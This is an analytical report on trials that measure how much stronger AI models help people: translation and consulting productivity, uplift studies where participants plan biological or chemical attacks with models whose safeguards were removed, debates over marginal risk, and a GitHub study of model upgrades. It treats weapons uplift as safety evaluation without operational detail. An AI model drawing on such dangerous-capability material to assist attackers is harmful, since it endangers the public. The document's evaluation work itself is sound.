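The slope by compute leaves out the no-AI group. In this trial it is −0.061, so a tenfold rise in compute reduced task time by an estimated 5.9%. With only 316 tasks, the 95% interval runs from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase (p ≈ 0.31). Detecting a slope of this size reliably would take about 2,400 tasks with AI.

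Merali nevertheless uses it to divide the yearly progress between greater compute and better algorithms, a term that here covers everything else that improved. The calculation has three steps:

1. Time falls by 0.0069 log points a month, or 0.083 a year.
2. Training compute grew 6.2-fold a year across the models, and log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 is 0.048. This is compute's contribution.
3. Dividing 0.048 by 0.083 gives compute 58% of the progress, which leaves 42% for algorithms.

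The paper's discussion section gives this split, but its abstract gives 56% and 44%. The abstract's figures can be reproduced with a monthly fall of 0.0071, from the regression without background adjustments, and 6.1-fold growth in compute. The paper gives both growth rates in the same paragraph.

A difference of two percentage points is small compared with the other uncertainties. Merali's references include an Epoch AI report whose title gives the growth in frontier training compute as four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute's share would be between 44% and 51%. The uncertainty in the compute slope matters far more. At one end of its interval, compute would account for more than all of the progress, and at the other, more compute would make people slower.

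Even precise slopes would not fully separate the benefit of compute from the benefit of better algorithms. The yearly total includes people without AI and the compute slope doesn't, so the share left for algorithms contains some of the benefit of having any AI at all. The compute slope may also include some of the benefit of better algorithms, because larger models tend to be newer. Merali describes a regression on both date and compute, but the appendix has no results from one. Such a regression might not have separated the two anyway, because there were only thirteen models and their size and date probably rise together.

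### What Merali registered

Researchers register trials in advance so readers can tell planned analyses from ones chosen after seeing the data. The translation trial closely followed its registered plan. In the registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), Merali planned to include 336 translators, thirteen models and a no-AI group. The main analysis would measure how productivity varied with compute.

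The 2025 paper gives that registration number as its own. Merali's separate registration of May 2025, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, fits the paper better, though still loosely. It describes a trial of white-collar work due to start that month.

| | Registered in May 2025 | Reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 13 |
| Professions | Managers, consultants, data analysts, solicitors, software engineers | Managers, consultants, data analysts |
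| People | 250, with three tasks each | Over 500, with about one task each |
| No-AI group | Not mentioned | About a third of tasks |
| Main analyses | Productivity by compute, and how it varies with ability | Time by release date, then by compute |

The public entry names two main analyses and doesn't mention release dates. The first is the compute slope, which was not statistically significant. The paper leads instead with the release-date slope, which was statistically significant. The second planned analysis, of whether less able people gain more, is missing from the paper, so the paper can't be used to check what the translation trial found about slower workers. The full analysis plan isn't public and could contain analyses that the entry leaves out. Plans also change for good reasons, and the solicitors and engineers may appear in a later paper.

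### Better models, but no better work

For the analytical tasks, Merali also collected 109 answers that eleven of the models wrote on their own, and had them graded in the same way. These grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 when working alone and about 4.3 with a model, whether the model was small or large.

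People improved on the answers of the weakest models, which scored about 3.5 on their own. Those given the strongest models would have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged, and most would have earned the $15 bonus. Chang and colleagues found a milder version of this with GPT-4o and multiple-choice questions.

The flat line has a slope of −0.03 points per tenfold rise, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.27. The interval excludes a rise as steep as the models' own, so people did lose much of the improvement. But it includes the 0.25 points per tenfold rise that Merali found among translators, so the two trials may not disagree about quality.

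Merali argues that people can improve only on answers slightly better than their own, and that they drag anything much better back towards their own level. Another possible explanation is that participants left out part of the task when they wrote their prompts, as many did in Chang and colleagues' study, so the strong models never produced their best answers. Merali's website recorded how people used the models, so grading the last draft in each chat log could help to show which explanation is right. If the draft scored 6 and the submitted memo scored 4, the participant made it worse, but if both scored 4, the prompt was probably at fault.

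In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) offer a theory of how a better model can fail to produce better results. In their mathematical model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who judges the AI correctly gets more done as it improves. A worker who overrates it puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger AI model reduces total output. A worker who underrates it puts in too much effort per project, so output still rises with the AI's scale, but more slowly.

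The theory fits a worker who trusts a chatbot and stops checking its output. It fits Merali's participants less well, because in the theory effort never makes a project worse, and Merali thinks their effort did. Testing the theory would also require knowing how good participants believed their model was, which Merali didn't report.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) also found that people's own skills predicted their forecasting results and the models' benchmark scores did not. But the study divided four models among only 14 three-person teams, so each model had three or four teams, and the study could have missed even a large difference between the models.

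### From task times to national productivity

Merali's most widely quoted figure is that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. It is based on a method from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which uses the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks to estimate the gain to the whole economy. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two inputs.

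Merali takes 19.9% as the share of tasks exposed to AI and 57% as labour's share of their cost. The remaining number is the gain on each task. Merali starts from an 81.3% rise in base earnings per minute among people with AI, and assumes that task times then fall by 8% a year. After five years, taken as typical of the decade, workers with AI are 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as workers without it, a boost of 175%:

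0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The method requires a cost saving, but Merali used a productivity boost. The two are close for small effects, since a worker who becomes 27% more productive needs 21% less time, but they are very different for large ones. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time, and using 64% in the formula gives a gain of 7.2%. Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, a saving of 100%, the gain would be 11.3%. That is the formula's maximum, and Merali's 20% is well above it.

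Formulas of this kind are accurate only for small changes. For large changes, the gain also depends on how much more people buy of whatever becomes cheaper. If the share of spending on each kind of task stayed the same, the gain would be about 12%.

The starting figure of 81.3% is also too high. It comes from dividing the $0.56 gain by $0.69, the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, instead of by the average for people without AI. People without AI earned an average of $0.98 a minute, and people with it earned $0.49 more, a rise of 50%.

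Earnings per minute are a risky measure because a few very fast workers can raise the average a lot. Suppose two people each take 20 minutes over a $15 task, so both earn $0.75 a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other takes 35. Their total time is still 40 minutes, but their average earnings rise to $1.71 a minute. Something similar may have happened in Merali's trial, where average earnings per minute rose by half while average time fell by only 6%.

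The table shows the effect of each correction, keeping Merali's 8% a year and five-year midpoint throughout.

| Starting point | Figure in the formula | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 81.3% rise in earnings per minute, as published | 175% boost | 19.9% |
| The same, converted to a cost saving | 64% saving | 7.2% |
| 50% rise in earnings per minute, converted | 56% saving | 6.4% |
| 9% saving in average time | 40% saving | 4.5% |

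Even the last row may be too high, because the 8% a year partly reflects the benefit of having any AI. The starting figure already includes that benefit, so the formula counts some of it twice. The calculation also compounds the 8% for five years, which assumes that later models will each add as much on the same tasks as earlier ones did.

Acemoglu assumed that only 23% of the tasks AI could do would be worth automating within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision. Merali also replaces this figure with 100%, arguing that running a language model costs almost nothing. In the translation trial, nearly 1,400 tasks with AI cost less than a dollar in total. That is a fair criticism of the 23%, but the price of running a model is only part of what it costs a company to use one. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas suggests that gains in experiments on narrow tasks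 may not show up in national figures because workers may lack training, use a model that isn't the best for the job, or use AI unproductively. In one survey Imas cites, only 36% of workers felt properly trained.

Much of the early response only repeated the trial's results. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI productivity improvements* (2026) reproduced the abstract, including the 20% figure, without assessing it. Qi and Wang cite the trial for its smaller gains on tasks that need tools.

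In the translation paper, Merali had used the same formula to project a gain of 6.9%. That estimate extended the line to models with about 100,000 times the compute of the largest in the trial, although the trial's models spanned only a little more than a hundredfold range. A year later the projection had nearly tripled, while the measured saving from a tenfold increase in compute had fallen from 8.9% to 5.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger projection came from a higher starting figure and a new way of extrapolating, not from evidence that people were gaining more from each step up in models.

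## Safety studies: does a new model add to what existing models already allow?

Merali's trials measured how much more a better model helps with paid work. AI companies run similar trials on work they want to prevent, such as planning a biological weapons attack. Before releasing a model, a company wants to know whether it would let someone do serious harm that they couldn't do otherwise. The company can compare the model with no AI or with the models people already have, and the same model can look dangerous in the first comparison but harmless in the second.

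### Why most control groups have only the internet

In most uplift studies of misuse, one group has a model and the internet, and the other has only the internet. This design suits the original worry about chatbots, that they could give a novice expert guidance that a search engine doesn't. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise starts with the risk when nobody uses a language model, then estimates how much the models add.

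*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study at Amazon in which people with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used a model, and a third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had written them. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological attacks.

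The third group's improvement is hard to interpret because nobody revised a plan without the model, and a second day's work might have improved the plans anyway. If some people had revised their plans with an older model, the study could have accounted for the extra day and measured what the newer model added.

An internet-only control group is harder to arrange now that search engines show AI-written answers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, note that some studies limit the control group to "2023 level online resources" to keep AI out. They warn that parts of the internet already look quite different from 2023, and suggest blocking certain search engines and websites and giving participants monitored devices to detect cheating.

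Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, "when AI models were much less capable", but its control groups have no model at all. GPT-4 was available in 2023, so a control group that matched this baseline would have a weaker model rather than none. The choice between these controls may make little difference. Gupta and colleagues describe a trial by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams with models from summer 2023 did not plan significantly better attacks than teams with only the internet. However, the trial had just 15 teams and could have missed a real benefit.

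Few companies had published any such trial by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Two models and one control group

That trial appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had one of the two models, with its safeguards removed so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

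| Group | Average score | Multiple of control | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

The multiples are Anthropic's and differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded scores. Dividing one by the other gives the incremental effect of Opus 4 over Sonnet 4 as a ratio:

2.53 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 1.5

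The control group's score cancels out, so this ratio equals 63 divided by 42, and its uncertainty comes only from the two groups with models. The size of that uncertainty depends on what the ± figures mean. A rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 1.9 if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, or 1.1 to 2.1 if they are the half-widths of 95% intervals. They are unlikely to be standard errors, because the control group would then need a few near-perfect plans among scores close to zero, and every participant's plan had critical failures.

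Opus 4 therefore probably helped more than Sonnet 4, but it could have helped anywhere from about 10% more to twice as much. In a group of nine, replacing one participant with someone who scores 45 points higher raises the average by 5 points. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may also have differed from the start. The Sonnet 4 group used an early snapshot that Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released model, which would exaggerate Opus 4's advantage.

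Going from no model to Sonnet 4 multiplies the score by 1.7 and adds 17 percentage points, while going from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 multiplies it by 1.5 and adds 21 points. The first step is therefore larger as a ratio and the second is larger as a difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Neither measure translates directly into risk here, because a plan's score is not a probability of harm.

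Anthropic had decided that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a multiple of 5, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a multiple of only 4. If raw uplift means a gain of 80 points, that threshold was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain was 75 points. The multiple also depends heavily on the control group's score. If AI in search results had raised that score to 35%, Opus 4's multiple would have fallen to 1.8 with no change in the model.

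Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a dangerous level of capability. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it did not apply to Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4 had been the only control, Opus 4's multiple would have been 1.5, and somebody applying the same threshold would have seen little to worry about. A threshold set for a model's total effect can't be reused for the effect it adds over another model.

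### Earlier models in later trials

Anthropic has since repeated another trial with several models. In this trial, biologists with PhDs write a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders count the critical failures, out of a possible 18. A critical failure is an error that would by itself make the whole procedure fail. The figures below are for groups that had access to a model and come from the system cards Anthropic published in February and April 2026.

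| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 4.3 | 3 |

Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but seems to have helped less. The most likely explanation is the difference in time limits, shown in the last column. Among the three Opus models, the groups with more days did better on both measures. Anthropic acknowledges that the time limits may account for some of the differences.

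A control group with the same deadline can help to correct for this. Anthropic's November 2025 card gave average scores of 0.668 for Opus 4.5 (Anthropic later published 0.61) and 0.498 for Opus 4, a difference of 34%. But Opus 4.5's control group also had more time and scored higher than Opus 4's, so Anthropic compared each model's group with its own control. Opus 4.5's group scored 1.97 times as high as its control, and Opus 4's scored 1.82 times as high. The multiple for Opus 4.5 is only 8% higher.

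Even that correction depends on how extra time helps. The multiples imply control scores of about 0.34 and 0.27. Dividing by these scores is right if extra days multiply everyone's score by the same amount. If extra days instead add the same number of points, subtracting the control scores is right. That leaves gains of 0.33 for Opus 4.5 and 0.22 for Opus 4, which makes the newer model's benefit nearly 50% larger. Giving both groups the same deadline would have removed the need to choose between the two methods.

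The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes closest to a proper weaker-model control, since both groups had 16 working hours spread over three days. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged about a third fewer critical failures than the 10 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes their protocols as significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet, but as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already published the 6.6 figure for Opus 4.6 in February, so the Opus 4.6 group had probably finished before the Mythos Preview group began. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to the two models. Mozannar and colleagues had the same problem when they added GPT-4o to a finished trial.

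Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview as an agent on the same task without a participant. Five runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as people who used the model. As in Merali's trial of consultants, people seem to have added little to what the strongest model could do alone.

Anthropic changed its threshold for concern during this series. In November 2025 the threshold was a multiple above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures, and Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first criterion, at 1.97. Anthropic warned at the time that this threshold was very conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin the procedure. By February 2026 the threshold was an average below 1.8, which Anthropic argued better reflects the obstacles people face in carrying out a protocol. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Because the threshold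 changed, failure counts are a better measure of how far models have progressed than whether each model met it.

Other trials have relied less on the earlier model. In one, biologists worked on a task that called for original ideas, some with a model and others with only the internet. Those with a model scored roughly twice as high, and scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With about ten people per group, only a very large difference would have shown up. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write attack scenarios, and graders judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. That comparison had no control group working at the same time.

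No trial in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 used an earlier model as a control. In one, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. In another, there were five three-person teams, each with a specialist in using language models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, urges Anthropic to scale up its tests with people and work with third parties on new ones.

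### Novices in a laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help novices do the practical work. Active Site, which ran the trial, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus.

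The treatment group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Only four of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI for the study anyway.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped. People who had them did better on four of the five separate tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of them reached the step. In an analysis devised afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with a model (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

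The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 1.42 is lower than Anthropic's 2.53 for written plans, but the interval only just includes 2.53, and a plan's score is a different measure from success in the lab. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

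The result provides very little evidence about how much a later model adds to earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the group with models could use it for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. But no group kept using only the older models. Comparing sessions before and after a release wouldn't isolate the new model's effect, because by then participants had weeks of practice and were working on different tasks. The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to mid-2025 models as these novices used them, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

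One of the researchers, writing for METR, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and said that most costs are fixed, so giving recruited participants another model is straightforward. A weaker-model control would cost more than adding a model because it needs a separate group, and a third group of the same size would have meant about 77 more people. A later trial could instead compare its results with the success rates of Active Site's control group, but those novices had the internet and habits of 2025.

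A smaller laboratory study hints at what a better model might add. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a standard biology task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. While planning the study, the researchers had tried a different version of ChatGPT, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but that impression comes from a pilot, and the study did not measure how much o1 added over the other version.

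### Does only the addition matter?

Many AI companies now judge a release by its marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines this as the difference in risk from a chosen reference point, and notes that companies don't share one. By the figures from Anthropic's 2025 trial, scores with Opus 4 were 2.5 times those with no AI and 1.5 times those with Sonnet 4. If the reference point were a rival's equally good model, already available, the multiple would be 1. Disagreements about marginal risk are mostly about whether a company may use this last comparison to justify a release.

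The argument for allowing a new model that helps attackers no more than existing ones is that keeping it off the market prevents no attacks, because attackers will use the best help available and can already get help that is just as good. Meanwhile, everyone with a legitimate use for the model loses out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It considers the added risk minimal if a model only matches what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

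*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But unlike a new signalling system, which usually replaces the old one, a new AI model is added to those already available. An attacker can then use both the old and new models, or turn to the new one when the old one refuses.

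The comparison also assumes that the existing model will stay available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall one whose weights are public. An open model that only matches a closed one may add nothing at release but a great deal once the closed model's provider tightens its safeguards. The paper says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make an open release depend on how much it adds to the previous one.

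If each of four successive models made people 1.5 times as capable as the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the last would make them about five times as capable as they were at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect, although they accept that smaller developers who can't afford to run a test on people may interpret its results by comparison with a stronger model.

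*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally favours measuring marginal risk where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But it raises the question of whether the reference point should include a company's own models, its competitors' models, or models that competitors are expected to release. If two companies each expect the other to release a dangerous model, both can argue that their own release adds nothing. Each is right if the other goes ahead, but if both act on this argument, they create a risk that neither would have accepted alone.

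Company rules mix the two approaches. Under the scaling policy Anthropic described in June 2026, a model crosses the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them. It crosses the second if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new ones. Neither definition refers to other models. A separate, relative clause requires Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed.

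The relative clause determines when to reassess risk, not how much risk is acceptable, but some of the conclusions also rest on relative arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on the model not advancing the frontier set by the company's most capable model. That is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound and the two models are equally accessible. Making a model more widely available can increase the risk even if its capability stays the same. Anthropic recognises this in its June card, which considers two additional ways that misaligned models could do harm on general release, compared with the restricted Mythos Preview.

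Amazon's criterion can support either approach. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the increase over what people can achieve with "other publicly available research or tools". Their examples are internet search, published literature and community forums, and their control group had a search engine. But a rival's chatbot is also publicly available. If it counts, every release by a competitor would make the criterion harder to meet, even if the danger from Amazon's own model stayed the same.

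The best argument for also tracking absolute capability is that a government preparing for an attack needs to know what a novice with today's AI can do, whichever company's release made it possible. The marginal figure is more useful to a company making a single decision, provided that it compares the new model with what people can actually get. A trial that removes the safeguards from both models doesn't quite make that comparison, since most attackers would face the existing model with its safeguards on.

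A trial with both kinds of control group would give both figures, but large trials take longer than companies usually allow between training a model and releasing it. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using benchmarks in between. It limits the proposal to decisions a company can reverse. For example, a company can strengthen a closed model's safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, but it can't recall an open-weight model after release.

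## What happened when working developers changed models

Safety trials have to give recruits an artificial task because nobody can watch real attackers at work. Software developers are much easier to watch, since many work in public on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They also change models every few months, so researchers can compare a stronger model with a weaker one on developers' own work without asking anyone to give up a tool.

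On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project as a pull request, and merging it makes the change part of the project. Comparing merge rates between models is misleading when different developers chose each model. For *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) collected pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026 that named the Anthropic model used. Within a week, 91.7% of those naming Opus 4.8 were merged, compared with 89.2% of those naming the stronger Fable 5. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

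### Difference-in-differences

When researchers can't assign models at random, they can look for an outside event that changed one group's model but not another's. Suppose a provider withdraws its newest model at the end of May. The insurer's northern office had been using it and has to go back to last year's model, which the southern office has used all along. The table shows how many claims each person closes per day.

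| Office | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern (new model, then last year's) | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Southern (last year's model throughout) | 15 | 14 | −1 |

Comparing the offices in May would credit the new model with five claims a day, but the northern staff may simply be faster. Comparing the northern office with itself would credit the model with three, but the southern office slowed down too, perhaps because of the summer holidays. Subtracting one change from the other removes both problems:

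(17 − 20) − (14 − 15) = −2

Losing the new model reduced output by two claims a day. This estimate uses difference-in-differences, which relies on the parallel trends assumption that the northern office would also have slowed by one claim a day if it had kept its model. If a storm hit only the north in June, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute its effect to the loss of the model. They can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the event.

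### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access until 1 July. The strongest model still available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, signs its work with the name of the model, and some developers leave that signature in their public pull request descriptions. Hua used these signatures to find 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The weaker-model control, which required no recruitment, was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 that summer and never named Fable 5.

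The analysis extends the four-number example to thousands of people and dozens of days:

Y = developer + day + β₀ × (before release) + β₁ × (first available) + β₃ × (restored) + error

Y is 1 if the developer merged the pull request within seven days and 0 if not. The developer term removes lasting differences between people, and the day term removes anything that affected everybody on the same date. The three β terms apply only to the Fable 5 users, and each compares one period with the suspension. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃, the terms for the two periods when Fable 5 was available.

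Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026, such as the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in July. The study compared the pull requests that 1,208 developers made with the old model in the week before each release with those they made with the new model in the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. This comparison is weaker than the suspension because the developers chose to switch, but it covers many more people. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

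| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Switching to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| Merged pull requests per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

The weekly figure pools six upgrades and compares developers who switched with others who didn't. None of the changes is statistically significant. Merge rates also fell by 0.7 points among developers who kept their old model, so there is little sign that the new models did harm.

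To check for parallel trends, Hua compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had the model. If the trends were parallel, the estimate should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but further from it than the main estimate is. The gap between the two groups may therefore change by a few points for reasons unrelated to Fable 5.

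### Could the study have found a difference?

In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of these developers merged all of theirs. A better model could therefore have raised the merge rate by at most 5.5 percentage points. The limit was probably lower, because some of the remaining pull requests may have failed for reasons no model could fix, such as a change of plan.

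Developers also tend to open a pull request at the end of a job. If a developer needs five attempts with Opus 4.8 and one with Fable 5, they still open one pull request in each case and merge it soon after. The merge rate therefore measures whether the developer kept the code, but not how long it took to get it right.

Hua addresses the ceiling problem by using outcomes that had more room to improve. Developers merged only about three-quarters of pull requests within an hour, and that share did not change. The merge rate also did not improve among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before the upgrade (−1.3 points compared with those who didn't switch, −6.9 to +4.3). But the one-hour measure starts when the developer opens the pull request, after most of the work is done.

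The number of merged pull requests per week is a better measure, because it has no upper limit and would rise if developers used the time they saved to do more, but its estimate is imprecise. Hua contrasts the result with Merali's finding that each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, but most of the upgrades in Hua's study replaced a model that was only about two months old. At 8% a year, two months of progress would save about 1.4%, well inside the interval. The estimate of +2.4% would compound to about 15% a year if it were real and repeated every two months. The two studies therefore don't conflict. Hua's comparison also stops a week after each release, which leaves developers little time to learn how to prompt the new model.

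### Who decides that the work is good

Hua checked who had merged a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study. In 95% of cases it was the person who had opened the pull request, and in 90% no other account had approved it. A merge therefore shows that the person who asked for the code was satisfied with it. If Fable 5 writes code that is easier to maintain or has fewer hidden bugs, a developer in a hurry may merge code from either model without noticing the difference. This would pull the estimate towards zero.

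Hua accepts that the estimates are too small if models differ mainly in ways that a second person would notice, but argues that a merge is still the best public sign that a developer thought the code worth keeping. The study tried to test this with pull requests to projects where the author had no visible role, since somebody else would presumably have to approve them. But GitHub doesn't show everyone's permissions, and authors had merged 94% of these pull requests themselves too.

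Automated checks are more useful evidence, since the author's standards don't decide whether a test passes. About 19% of the pull requests that ran checks failed at least one, which left plenty of room for improvement. Switching to a newer model made no clear difference to that rate, and the interval rules out a fall of more than 1.4 percentage points. Reversals of merged code could also have revealed bad work, but at 0.3% of pull requests they were too rare to compare.

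### Access is not use

People who regained Fable 5 mostly didn't go back to it. During its first three days, 82% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. The share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when most named Opus 4.8, and recovered to only 27% afterwards. Until 7 July, Anthropic limited how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5. It had also released another model, Sonnet 5, the day before access returned.

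A model can't affect work that people do without it, so low use dilutes the estimate. Averaged over the two periods of access, use was 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. Dividing the 1.4 points by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0). The division assumes that access made no difference to pull requests written with other models.

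During the suspension, these developers left about 8% of their pull requests unmerged. An effect of 8 points, the upper end of that interval, would mean that nearly all of those would have been merged with Fable 5. The suspension alone therefore can't rule out even the largest benefit this outcome could show.

The result also depends on fewer people than the full group of 297. Only 84 of them opened a pull request with Claude's signature during the suspension. After access returned, one developer wrote more than a quarter of the group's signed pull requests, using a custom signature that left out the model's name. The main analysis counts every pull request equally, so prolific developers dominate it. When Hua counted at most 20 pull requests per person, the effect of access rose to 3.6 points (−1.1 to +8.3).

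Hua adds that the group did not slow down without Fable 5. Counting all their pull requests, signed or not, these developers opened 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. These figures leave out the three days when Fable 5 was new, when the study's totals imply that the group opened nearly ten a day. Developers entered the group by opening a pull request in those three days, which were all weekdays, so the count was bound to be high and isn't evidence that Fable 5 doubled their output. The steady pace in the other periods is also weak evidence about Fable 5's effect, because few of the pull requests in July can be traced to it.

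Low use doesn't affect the upgrade comparison, because pull requests made after a release were counted only if they named the new model. The comparison's narrow interval is good evidence that a newer model barely changes whether developers keep the code they ask for, though we can infer little from it about how many hours the code took.

### Work the older model could already do

Hua thinks the main reason for the result is that developers give AI agents tasks the older model can already handle. In an Anthropic survey that the study cites, 132 of the company's engineers and researchers said they mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. If developers keep the difficult jobs for themselves, a model's advantage on those jobs will have little effect on the results.

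The near-perfect merge rates fit this explanation, and so does the finding that people who switched didn't seem to give the new model harder work. Their descriptions weren't longer than those of people who didn't switch, and didn't mention more files or more new features. These are crude signs of difficulty, though, since a one-line description can cover a week's work.

The 1.8-fold speed-up from Fable 5 in METR's pilot also fits, because METR had chosen a long task that could always be done faster. Both results could be right if the stronger model helps a great deal with hard work but developers rarely give it hard work. In that case, the benefit of an upgrade would grow as people learned what they could hand over, and this growth would not show up in a study of the first week. But the merge record would also look much the same if Fable 5 had saved every developer an hour a day that they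 spent on something other than pull requests. A study would have to measure developers' time to tell these explanations apart.

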